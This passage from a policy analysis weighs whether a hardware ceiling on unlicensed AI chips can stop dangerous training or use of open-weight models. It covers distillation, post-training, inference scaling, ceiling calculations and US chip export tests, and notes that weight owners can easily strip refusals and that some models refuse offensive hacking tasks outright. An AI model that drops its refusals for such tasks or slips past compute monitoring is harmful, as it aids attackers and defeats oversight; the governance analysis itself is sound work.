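That lag probably doesn't apply to hacking. If it did, a gaming computer would match Mythos Preview by April 2027 at the latest. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Its calculation also assumed that the model works with about 8,000 tokens at a time, but a long attack on a computer network requires the model to keep track of a great deal of text. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits shrinks from about 40 billion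 parameters to about 25 billion.

A more recent forecast suggests a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at an engineering conference, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. That would be around the end of 2027, almost two years after Opus 4.6 came out. This is one speaker's guess, and he is an enthusiast for running AI at home, so his bias is more likely to make the date too early than too late.

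Home computers can already run AI models well enough for much ordinary work. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested gaming cards as a way for small businesses to run open models on their own premises, because they considered an H100 too expensive for such firms. A regulator who wanted to control all hardware that can run a useful model would have to license these businesses too.

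### Training a published model further

Post-training begins where the original developer stopped, so only the additional operations count toward the minimum. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion new tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would finish in a little over two days. Changing every parameter takes several times as much memory as running the model, but common methods add a small set of new parameters and train only those. With these methods, a gaming card is enough for small models and a few H100s for much larger ones.

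It is less clear how much ability a small amount of post-training adds. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) wrote that such training usually adjusts a model's general ability without raising it much, though it can greatly improve a narrow skill such as mathematics. They estimated that a language model's performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once further training reaches 14.4 percent of the original training compute.

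GLM-5.3 suggests that the effect can be much larger. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. In a test with 869 exercises in attacking software, GLM-5.2 completed 39 within six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293. Z.ai wrote that as it scaled up post-training, hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected.

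The card does not give the number of operations, and Z.ai has far more hardware and expertise than a hobbyist. So GLM-5.3 shows that a published base model can contain a lot of unused potential for hacking, but not that someone with sixteen chips could bring it out.

Removing a model's refusals is easier than adding a skill. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this easily. Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

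### Teaching a small model with a large one

Distillation moves ability from a model that needs a server to one that fits on a home computer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters. That version scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in Epoch AI's data. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, four months older, scored 47 percent, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model from September 2024, scored 60 percent. DeepSeek later did the same with an 8-billion-parameter model, which needs only about 4 gigabytes for its weights. It scored 61 percent, compared with 31 percent for GPT-4 in 2023.

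A count of the small model's training operations leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can cut training compute by up to about 90 percent. Someone with hardware below the ceiling could train a student of this size, particularly if they start from a published base model. The student may copy its teacher well only on the kinds of problems in its training examples, so a good score on science questions doesn't show that it could help with a long laboratory project.

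A developer can also distill a closed model by paying for access and collecting its answers, so keeping weights secret does not fully block this route. American companies and security agencies stepped up their efforts against distillation in 2026. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Chinese models do not depend entirely on copying, because Moonshot improved Kimi during this campaign. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own designs. If that is right, stopping distillation would slow the spread of dangerous abilities less than American companies hope.

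### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each task usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform about as well as one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount on each task can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

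The minimum for this route is the number of operations a person can run at the time of use, which depends on the speed of the hardware and how long the owner will wait. A gaming card that generates 50 tokens a second would need 23 days to generate 100 million. That is too slow for a company serving customers but might not deter someone planning an attack.

The cost on rented chips is already small. A 100-million-token run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult tests had been falling five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a method that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in two to three years.

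Extra attempts help most when the user can easily tell which one worked. This is often true of hacking, because the user can see whether an attack got into the system. But testing each plan for making a pathogen takes laboratory work, so a thousand plans may be no more useful than one.

### Capping post-training

MIRI's draft treaty would exempt existing models from its training limits but cap any post-training of them at 10^23 FLOP. A single limit on cumulative operations would be too strict for these models. A student who spent an afternoon adapting Kimi K2.5 would exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit, because the model's cumulative training would total 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

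The cap of 10^23 FLOP is about 2.5 percent of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, well below the level at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting further training. It is a strict limit for large companies but hard to enforce on small owners, because sixteen H100s at full speed would reach it in 73 days with no inspector watching. Most of the risky changes, such as removing refusals, need far less compute than the cap allows.

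MIRI relies mainly on acting early, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. This argument is strong for models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face, the website that distributes most open models, counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and no government could recall them all.

But acting early means prohibiting models before anyone has shown that they are dangerous, and it is already rather late to prevent hacking this way. If the agreement took effect in 2028, it would exempt every model published before then, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. MIRI accepts this because it considers existing models far short of superintelligence. A government more worried about cyberattacks would need to restrict some of the exempt models by name, but it could do little to enforce those restrictions on private machines.

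### Counting reused compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would instead change how regulators count compute. Once further training exceeds 15 percent of a model's original compute, they propose counting it toward the US reporting threshold then in force. For a model distilled from another, regulators should assume that distillation reduced the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Under that rule, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold of 10^25. They propose a smaller adjustment, of 20 to 76 percent, for developers who enlarge an existing model and continue training it. They also want regulators to account for extra inference.

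These rules would make it harder for a known company to keep a strong model just under a legal limit. They are less precise than they look, because Pistillo and Villalobos took their savings figures from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. Compliance would also be hard to check. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to tell whether someone had avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

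Better counting does little to help an unlicensed ceiling. A regulator can adjust the total for a model it knows about, but someone who owns a few chips and downloads a model has no duty to report anything. To prevent that person from using GLM-5.3, the ceiling would have to be below six H100s, and to prevent the use of smaller models, it would have to be below one gaming card. A ceiling that low does not meet the condition *O* < *C* < *M*.

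### Controlling the release of weights

The remaining place to intervene is before a model's weights are published, and companies have begun to do this voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

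Two weeks gives the rest of the world little time to prepare, but it lets the developer look for dangers before the decision becomes irreversible. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If an ability is really gone, the user has to train it back in, which should be harder than removing a refusal. It is uncertain how much harder, because a model that is very good at programming already has most of the skills involved.

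A government could make such steps compulsory and forbid the release of models that fail a test. This would protect a hardware ceiling better than adjusting the ceiling would, because the strongest open models come from a few companies with large data centers, and the licensing authority would already know who they are. At least the United States and China would have to cooperate, since a model released in either country becomes available everywhere.

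A ban on releasing model weights would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that requires the weights. And a ban would not stop anyone from stealing them.

### Preparing for models that are already public

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. Large software companies can do a lot in that time, but hospitals and town governments that update their computers once a year cannot.

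Some defenses don't require knowing which model an attacker has. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks relied on the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, which a browser maker could shorten. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and this works the same whether the buyer's plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. No comparable defense exists against a superintelligence, which is why MIRI puts so much weight on never training one.

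### What a ceiling can still do

Once a dangerous model is public, a hardware ceiling can limit how much each person runs it but can no longer stop them from running it. At a tenth of full speed, sixteen H100s running a 32-billion-parameter model would generate about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 250 AI agents at 100 tokens a second each. A data center with 100,000 H100s could run about 1.5 million agents.

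That difference matters when harm grows with the number of copies. A criminal group with 250 agents could attack many companies, but not every company in a country at once. Automated AI research also benefits from many agents and needs hardware for experiments. In both cases the ceiling would reduce the harm and slow it down. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a single copy working for a few weeks, and the ceiling makes almost no difference there.

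The ceiling limits each owner separately, so it would not prevent thousands of people from each running a few copies of a dangerous model. But inspectors could look for a model the government had banned in the licensed data centers. Scher and colleagues already want inspectors to determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. An attacker who needed millions of copies would have to evade those inspections or secretly assemble the hardware from thousands of small sites.

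## Turning a limit on operations into a limit on machines

A hardware ceiling does more against someone who wants to train a new model than against someone who downloads one, because training takes so many more operations. To choose the ceiling, a regulator has to convert the minimum dangerous compute, *M*, from a number of operations into a number of chips. The total number of operations that a group of chips performs is

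*F* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, *u* is the share of that peak that they achieve in practice, and *t* is the running time in seconds. Chips in a training run never reach their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. A developer who can train a model with 8-bit numbers without making it worse will therefore finish in about half the time.

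### What sixteen H100s can do

For their ceiling of sixteen H100s, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50 percent of peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic." Each chip then does about 10^15 useful operations per second, and the sixteen together do 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin under the draft treaty, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the prohibition would begin.

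MIRI thinks a run of that length would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it.

The ceiling does almost nothing to enforce the lower threshold. Developers are supposed to get approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but sixteen unregistered H100s pass that level in a week and reach about 5 × 10^23 in a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could feasibly reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips. To keep a year-long run below 10^22, the ceiling would have to be about 0.3 H100s, or one good gaming card.

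This weakens the treaty's protection against secret research. The hundredfold gap between the two thresholds is meant to absorb algorithmic improvements that inspectors don't know about, but it works only for people who obey the monitoring rule. Someone who ignores the rule can do half of 10^24 FLOP in a year on unmonitored hardware. With a secret twofold improvement in efficiency, the result would match a 10^24 FLOP run using the old methods, which is the most that MIRI assumes to be safe.

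### Working backward from a minimum

A regulator with an estimate of *M* can turn the formula around to find the ceiling, *C*:

*C* = *M* / (*k* × *s* × *u* × *t*)

The new term, *k*, is a safety margin. If *k* is ten, the unlicensed hardware can do only a tenth of *M* in the time allowed.

Suppose, for illustration, that *M* is 10^25 FLOP, the margin is ten, and nobody would keep a secret training run going for more than a year. The unlicensed hardware may then do at most 10^24 FLOP in a year. One H100 doing 10^15 useful operations per second performs about 3.2 × 10^22 operations a year, so the ceiling is about 32 H100s. These inputs are all assumptions, and *M* in particular is only a round number.

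Changing one assumption at a time gives these ceilings:

| Change to the example | Ceiling (H100s) |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit | 63 |
| 4-bit precision | 16 |
| 25 percent of peak speed instead of 50 | 63 |
| 80 percent of peak speed | 20 |
| Run of three months instead of a year | 127 |
| Run of two years | 16 |
| No safety margin | 317 |
| Margin of 100 | 3 |
| *M* of 10^24 FLOP | 3 |
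| *M* of 10^26 FLOP | 317 |

Doubling any term in the denominator halves the ceiling, so the terms differ in importance only because some are much more uncertain than others. The ceiling is 5 chips if precision, share of peak and run length all take their strictest values in the table, and about 500 if they all take their loosest. The choice of margin alone can change the result as much as those three together. The uncertainty about *M* is far larger, since the estimates based on brains and evolution extend up to 10^41 FLOP. A regulator would therefore gain little from measuring the share of peak speed more exactly.

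Precision still deserves some attention because developers can change it without buying more hardware. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but newer chips do. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, as 419 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 838 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits. The treaty's unit, the H100-equivalent, does not reflect this gain because it is based on either 16-bit speed or Total Processing Performance, which multiplies speed by bit length and so is the same at all three precisions. If developers learn to train well at 4 bits, sixteen H100-equivalents of newer chips could perform 10^24 operations in one year instead of two.

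The draft's rule for counting the operations in a training run accounts for precision. Inspectors would count either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company could not make a declared run look smaller by using shorter numbers. But nobody counts the operations on undeclared chips, so their only limit is how much they can compute.

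The formula also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which slow down large models on small clusters. It therefore tends to overestimate what a small group of chips can do, which is the safer direction for an error.

### How long someone would wait

Run length seems the easiest input to choose, since companies have rarely trained a model for more than a few months. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one who started earlier.

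A little algebra gives the best length. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date and lasts *L* years. It uses the methods and chips available when it started, so if progress multiplies the value of each year's computing by *p* annually, the run is worth

*L* × *p*^(−*L*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/ln *p*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, so *p* is about 4. The best length is then 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median. Its uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months.

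The best length for a run is different for someone who already owns as much hardware as the ceiling allows. Faster chips don't help them, because the ceiling limits total speed, so only better algorithms are worth waiting for. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best run lasts about eleven months, and if they improve sixfold, about seven. A one-year run is a reasonable assumption if research continues.

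This assumption is worse under MIRI's treaty. If a research ban slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.26 a year, slow enough for the gap between MIRI's thresholds to last twenty years, the best run length would rise to more than four years, and the ceiling in the example would be 7 H100s, not 32. The ban would keep *M* from falling, but it would also remove a secret developer's main reason to hurry. The developer would still have other reasons, since chips fail and each extra month gives someone another chance to reveal the project. Still, a government or a patient group might well accept a two-year wait.

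Anyone who proposes limits on both operations and speed has assumed a run length, even without mentioning one. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would require reports on any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed of about 1,000 H100s. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

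Aguirre would also prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* add a rule that tightly linked clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. A cluster just below that speed would take about 32 years to reach the prohibited level. Aguirre's hardware threshold is more than sixty times as high as MIRI's, but it protects his training limit better than MIRI's protects its own, because his training limit is a thousand times as high. But if 10^25 FLOP is already dangerous, the same cluster could reach that level in four months.

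### The closing date

The ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the safe ceiling must fall by the same factor. Scher and colleagues make the same point about their own limit, noting that if *g* is 3, the size of cluster that governments must monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year.

At some point the safe ceiling falls to *O*, the computing power that ordinary people own. Call this the closing date. It arrives after

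*T* = ln(*C*/*O*) / ln *g*

years, if *O* stays the same.

One strong gaming card can serve as *O*. By NVIDIA's figures, an RTX 5090 has either 0.21 or 0.42 of an H100's 16-bit speed, depending on how precisely the card adds up its results, so 0.3 is a fair middle value. A ceiling of 32 H100s falls to 0.3 of an H100 in about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and about 2.6 years if *g* is 6.

Gaming cards are also getting faster. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is about three times as fast as the RTX 3090 of 2020, which is growth of about 1.28-fold a year. If that continues, the closing date comes sooner, after about 3.5 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress (*g* = 3) and 2.3 years at the faster one (*g* = 6). Growth may slow, however. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a leaker's claim that NVIDIA's next gaming cards could be more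 than a year away because the company is concentrating on data centers. But algorithmic progress matters much more than faster cards, so even if gaming cards stopped improving altogether, a regulator would gain only nine months at *g* = 3 and four months at *g* = 6.

A gaming card would not yet be dangerous on the closing date, because the tenfold margin means one card would still need ten years to perform *M* operations. If cards did not improve further, one card could perform *M* operations in a single year about 2.1 years after the closing date at *g* = 3, or about 1.3 years after it at *g* = 6.

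Businesses and universities would exceed the ceiling much sooner than households. A small firm with eight gaming cards owns about 2.4 H100-equivalents, and the safe ceiling in the example falls to that level in 2.4 years at the slower rate. A university laboratory with sixteen H100s would need a license within eight months at the slower rate and in less than five months at the faster one.

### What a regulator can do with the date

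Goodman and colleagues made this kind of forecast for supercomputers in 1995, when they estimated how soon machines that governments could not control would be powerful enough for the military applications worth protecting. Such a forecast gives a government a deadline for replacing the ceiling.

One candidate is a security mechanism built into the chips. It would let inspectors monitor the chips remotely without gathering them in one place, though inspectors would still need to know where they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version good enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be ready in months. They think adding it to existing chips would take another one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips. The total is three to seven years, and the closing date is 2.6 to 4.2 years away, so a government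 that started this work only after the ceiling was in force would probably finish too late.

The date also helps a government decide whether a ceiling is worth the trouble. MIRI's agreement might take one or two years to come into force. If *g* is 3, a ceiling of 32 chips should fall to 11 after one year and 4 after two. Even in the 120 days that the draft allows for registering and gathering chips, it should fall to 22. If a ceiling would be useful for only a few months after the law took effect, the government should put its effort into controlling the release of models or improving defenses.

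A sudden algorithmic advance could bring the date forward. A sevenfold advance like the transformer would make a date 4.2 years away arrive about 1.8 years sooner. Scher and colleagues note that steady threefold progress would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, while a sudden jump might give little. A halt to training would not rule out such jumps. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies warns that people could study the inner workings of existing language models and use what they learn about intelligence to invent more efficient algorithms.

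### Eight, sixteen or sixty-four

Yudkowsky and Soares did not derive their figure of eight chips from a formula. At MIRI's assumed speed, eight H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in four years.

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly because it fits their limits on training: a prohibited run would take two years at that size. With the research ban in place, they think training on such a small scale probably poses minimal risk. They also cite the practical reasons already mentioned: the price near $500,000, the small number of private owners and the difficulty of finding small clusters. They add that the number might have to come down to eight.

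The practical reasons concern *O* and what inspectors can do, and they would be just as strong if *M* were a thousand times lower. Only the argument from the training limits connects the ceiling to danger, and it depends on whether 10^24 FLOP is safe.

When MIRI announced the agreement on LessWrong, one commenter thought a limit of sixteen H100s was too low and proposed about 64. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s nearly 2,000 years. The commenter argued that people should be free to own more because those runs had not caused a catastrophe. With 64 H100s, training a model as good as the largest ones would still take fifty years even if algorithms improved tenfold.

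MIRI's team replied that the two sides were starting from different training limits, 10^24 FLOP in one case and 5 × 10^26 in the other, and that this largely explained the disagreement. They also recommended doing the calculation with 8-bit precision. The inputs, side by side, are:

| | Commenter | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Training run to prevent, after any allowance for better algorithms | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
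| Useful speed of one H100 | 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| How long the run should take | 50 years | 2 years |
| Ceiling | about 64 | 16 |

MIRI's explanation is right but incomplete. The training limits differ by a factor of fifty even after the commenter's allowance for better algorithms, but the ceilings differ only fourfold because the commenter wanted a much longer delay. With 8-bit precision, the commenter's method gives 32 chips instead of 64. If MIRI required a fifty-year delay for its own limit, its ceiling would be less than one H100.

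Each side has a weak assumption. The commenter's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is meant to last fifty years, but at *g* = 3 it would run out in about two. The other side relies on the largest models having done no great harm while companies controlled them, but the same models might be more dangerous with an owner nobody was watching. Still, the commenter's caution about the length of the delay is hard to dismiss, because two years is a short time for an agreement that might have to last decades.

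### How large the margin should be

A safety margin has to cover errors in the estimate of *M* and any progress before the next review. A tenfold margin would not cover one year of progress at *g* = 3 combined with another jump as large as the transformer, which together would reduce *M* about 22-fold.

Under the liability rules in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, developers whose models stay at least ten times below the compute caps could avoid the strictest liability for harm. If that margin proved too small, people could still sue the developer. An error in a hardware ceiling is harder to correct, because nobody may know who owns the hardware, so the ceiling needs a larger margin.

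The margin needed depends on how uncertain *M* is. Suppose the best guess is 10^25 FLOP and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There is then about a 16 percent chance that the true minimum is below 10^24 FLOP, which would make a tenfold margin too small. Reducing the chance of too small a margin to 1 percent takes a margin of about 210, which means a ceiling of one or two H100s. Doubling the standard deviation to two orders of magnitude squares the margin needed for the same 1 percent chance, raising it to about 45,000.

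A large margin has two costs. It brings more people under the licensing rules, and it brings the closing date nearer. With *M* at 10^25 FLOP and the other assumptions of the example unchanged, the costs look like this:

| Margin | Ceiling (H100s) | Price of that hardware in 2025 | Closing date if *g* = 3 | Closing date if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 317 | $10 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
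| 10 | 32 | $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 30 | 11 | $330,000 | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 3 | $100,000 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | $10,000 | now | now |

At the slower rate of progress, each tenfold increase in the margin means the ceiling lasts about two years less. With a margin of 100, a single standard server with eight H100s would need a license, and inspectors would have to look for clusters far smaller than the ones they already expect to have trouble finding. A margin of 1,000 puts the limit at one gaming card. That is the largest margin the example allows, because anything bigger would require licenses for household computers. If *M* is uncertain by two orders of magnitude, even that margin leaves about a 7 percent chance that the ceiling is too high.

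A regulator who believes that *M* is much higher can set a higher ceiling. Several brain-based estimates are around 10^32 FLOP. If that is the best guess and the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, there is a 1 percent chance that *M* is below about 10^25, and a ceiling of about 300 H100s would be low enough. So a wide range of estimates doesn't by itself rule out a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the low end of the range, which has the least evidence behind it.

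The acceptable chance of error depends on the danger. For a ceiling meant to make cyberattacks slower and more expensive, a 16 percent chance of error may be tolerable. Someone who thinks one mistake would kill everyone could not accept 16 percent, and probably not even 1 percent. That person would need a margin so large that the limit would cover ordinary computers unless *M* is very high.

The bell curve probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because it describes uncertainty about methods like today's. No practical margin would cover the success of an approach to AI other than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Scher and colleagues expect such approaches to need far less computing power, and they say their agreement would not hold if one succeeded.

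Regulators who review the ceiling more often can make a smaller allowance for ordinary progress. At *g* = 3, a regulator who revises the ceiling once a year needs a threefold allowance for the progress expected between revisions, while one who revises it every three months needs a factor of only about 1.3. At *g* = 6, the factors are 6 and 1.6. However, frequent revisions keep changing the legal limit, and people who bought their chips lawfully in the spring may need a license for them by the autumn.

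## Telling AI hardware from ordinary computers

A ceiling of sixteen H100s is easy to apply to people who own H100s, but most owners of fast chips have other kinds, and an official has to decide whether those count and for how much. Games, weather forecasts and film effects often use the same kinds of chips that train AI models, because they also need fast arithmetic. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips.

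American export rules are useful for comparing the possible tests, because NVIDIA has redesigned its chips for China several times to comply with them. The table compares four of its products, using the company's specifications. TPP (Total Processing Performance) is the speed score in the export rules, and memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

| Chip | Market | TPP | TPP per mm² of chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Direct links to other chips (GB/s) |
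|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 15,840 | 19 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H200 | Data centers | 15,840 | 19 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H20 | Data centers in China | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,792 | None |

A rule based only on speed would control the gaming card more strictly than the H20, which NVIDIA built for data centers, but one based on memory or links between chips would do so much less strictly.

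### Speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives the formula for the score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. By convention each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. An H100 does 495 trillion steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. An RTX 5090 does about 209.5 trillion, which gives 2 × 209.5 × 16 = 6,704, or 42 percent of an H100's score. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

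Any chip scoring 4,800 or more is in the strictest category. The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card of 2022, scores about 5,300. Its normal sales in China ended in late 2023, as PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* reports. NVIDIA then made a slower version for that market, the 4090D. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* gives its speed as 73.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary graphics arithmetic, against 82.6 trillion for the original. That 11 percent cut lowers the score to about 4,700, below the threshold, but would make little difference to a gamer or an AI laboratory.

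This kind of redesign is a problem for any limit on single chips. It matters less for a ceiling on total computing power, because someone using 4090Ds instead of 4090s could own only about 12 percent more cards before reaching the ceiling.

### Speed for the chip's size

A limit on each chip's speed also encourages makers to sell smaller chips just under the limit, since buyers can install more of them. The export rules therefore use a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more, and in a milder one if its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding a large piece of cheap, older silicon.

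The H20 fits into the gap that these rules leave. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, where another restriction begins, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. NVIDIA did this by making the chip as large as an H100 but about a seventh as fast. Chipmakers have to waste silicon to get around a density limit, so the limit at least makes avoidance expensive.

Density is a poor way to recognize ordinary computers, because gaming chips have high densities too. NVIDIA's RTX 5070, a gaming card launched at $549 in 2025, scores about 1,976 with a density of about 7.5. Without the exemption for consumer products, it would be in the same category as an H100.

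### Memory

NVIDIA reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but left it with faster memory than the H100, so it runs trained models faster. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that exporting the H20 to China would require a license after all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, added memory bandwidth to the published rules. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a license to send advanced AI chips to China. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule's two examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

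The rule has several defenses against redesign. Its bandwidth limit covers both high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind in most data-center chips, and the graphics memory in gaming cards, so a maker can't avoid the limit by switching from HBM to graphics memory. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. A chip made for China, like the H20, has almost no American sales, so its allowance would be close to zero.

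The rule may still leave a gap, because memory that a chip reaches through its links to other hardware can count as link bandwidth instead, which the rule does not limit. But the applicant has to report the link bandwidth, and officials could refuse the license because of it.

Memory bandwidth separates gaming cards from data-center chips better than speed does. An RTX 5090 has 42 percent of the H100's score but 53 percent of its bandwidth, so the bandwidth gap between them is small. But it has only 37 percent of the newer H200's bandwidth and less than a quarter of its memory. A test for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone would exempt nearly all gamers, but it would miss NVIDIA's L40S, a data-center chip with ordinary graphics memory.

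### Links between chips

The first version of the export rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions. The company then made the A800, which was just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second, and slowed the H100's links to make the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The slower links made the work harder, but good engineers could work around them.

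The October 2023 version of the rule brought the A800 under control by dropping the test of link speed. But that test is the easiest way to exempt gaming cards. NVIDIA's current gaming cards can communicate with one another only through the computer's motherboard, at up to about 128 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for an H100. A threshold of 200 would exempt them all and still cover the H20. However, it would also exempt a warehouse full of gaming cards, so it would not work for a ceiling on total computing power.

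### What the maker sells it for

The export rules also depend on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." This test exempts gamers without requiring a regulator to find a performance threshold that fits them. A maker would find it hard to avoid the test by slightly changing a chip's speed, but could try to do so through advertising and packaging. The chip design alone may not show whether a product is meant for datacenters, since NVIDIA uses the same design in the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card that it also sells in a version for servers.

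A buyer can also ignore the label and put gaming cards in a data center.

Factories need a different test because they may not know what a customer's chip is for. Under the 2025 rule, a factory making an advanced processor had to presume it was a data-center AI chip. Either a specification sheet from an approved designer or a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors could overcome that presumption. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These increases follow the growth of ordinary chips, as the supercomputer limits did in the 1990s, and don't account for the falling amount of compute that dangerous AI requires. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

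### How American rules treat a gaming card

A gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 is outside these chip controls. At 4,800 or above, it is controlled, but its seller can use one of the two license exceptions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. NAC covers exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and the seller must notify the government first. ACA covers other destinations and requires no notice. Data-center chips in the strictest category do not qualify for NAC.

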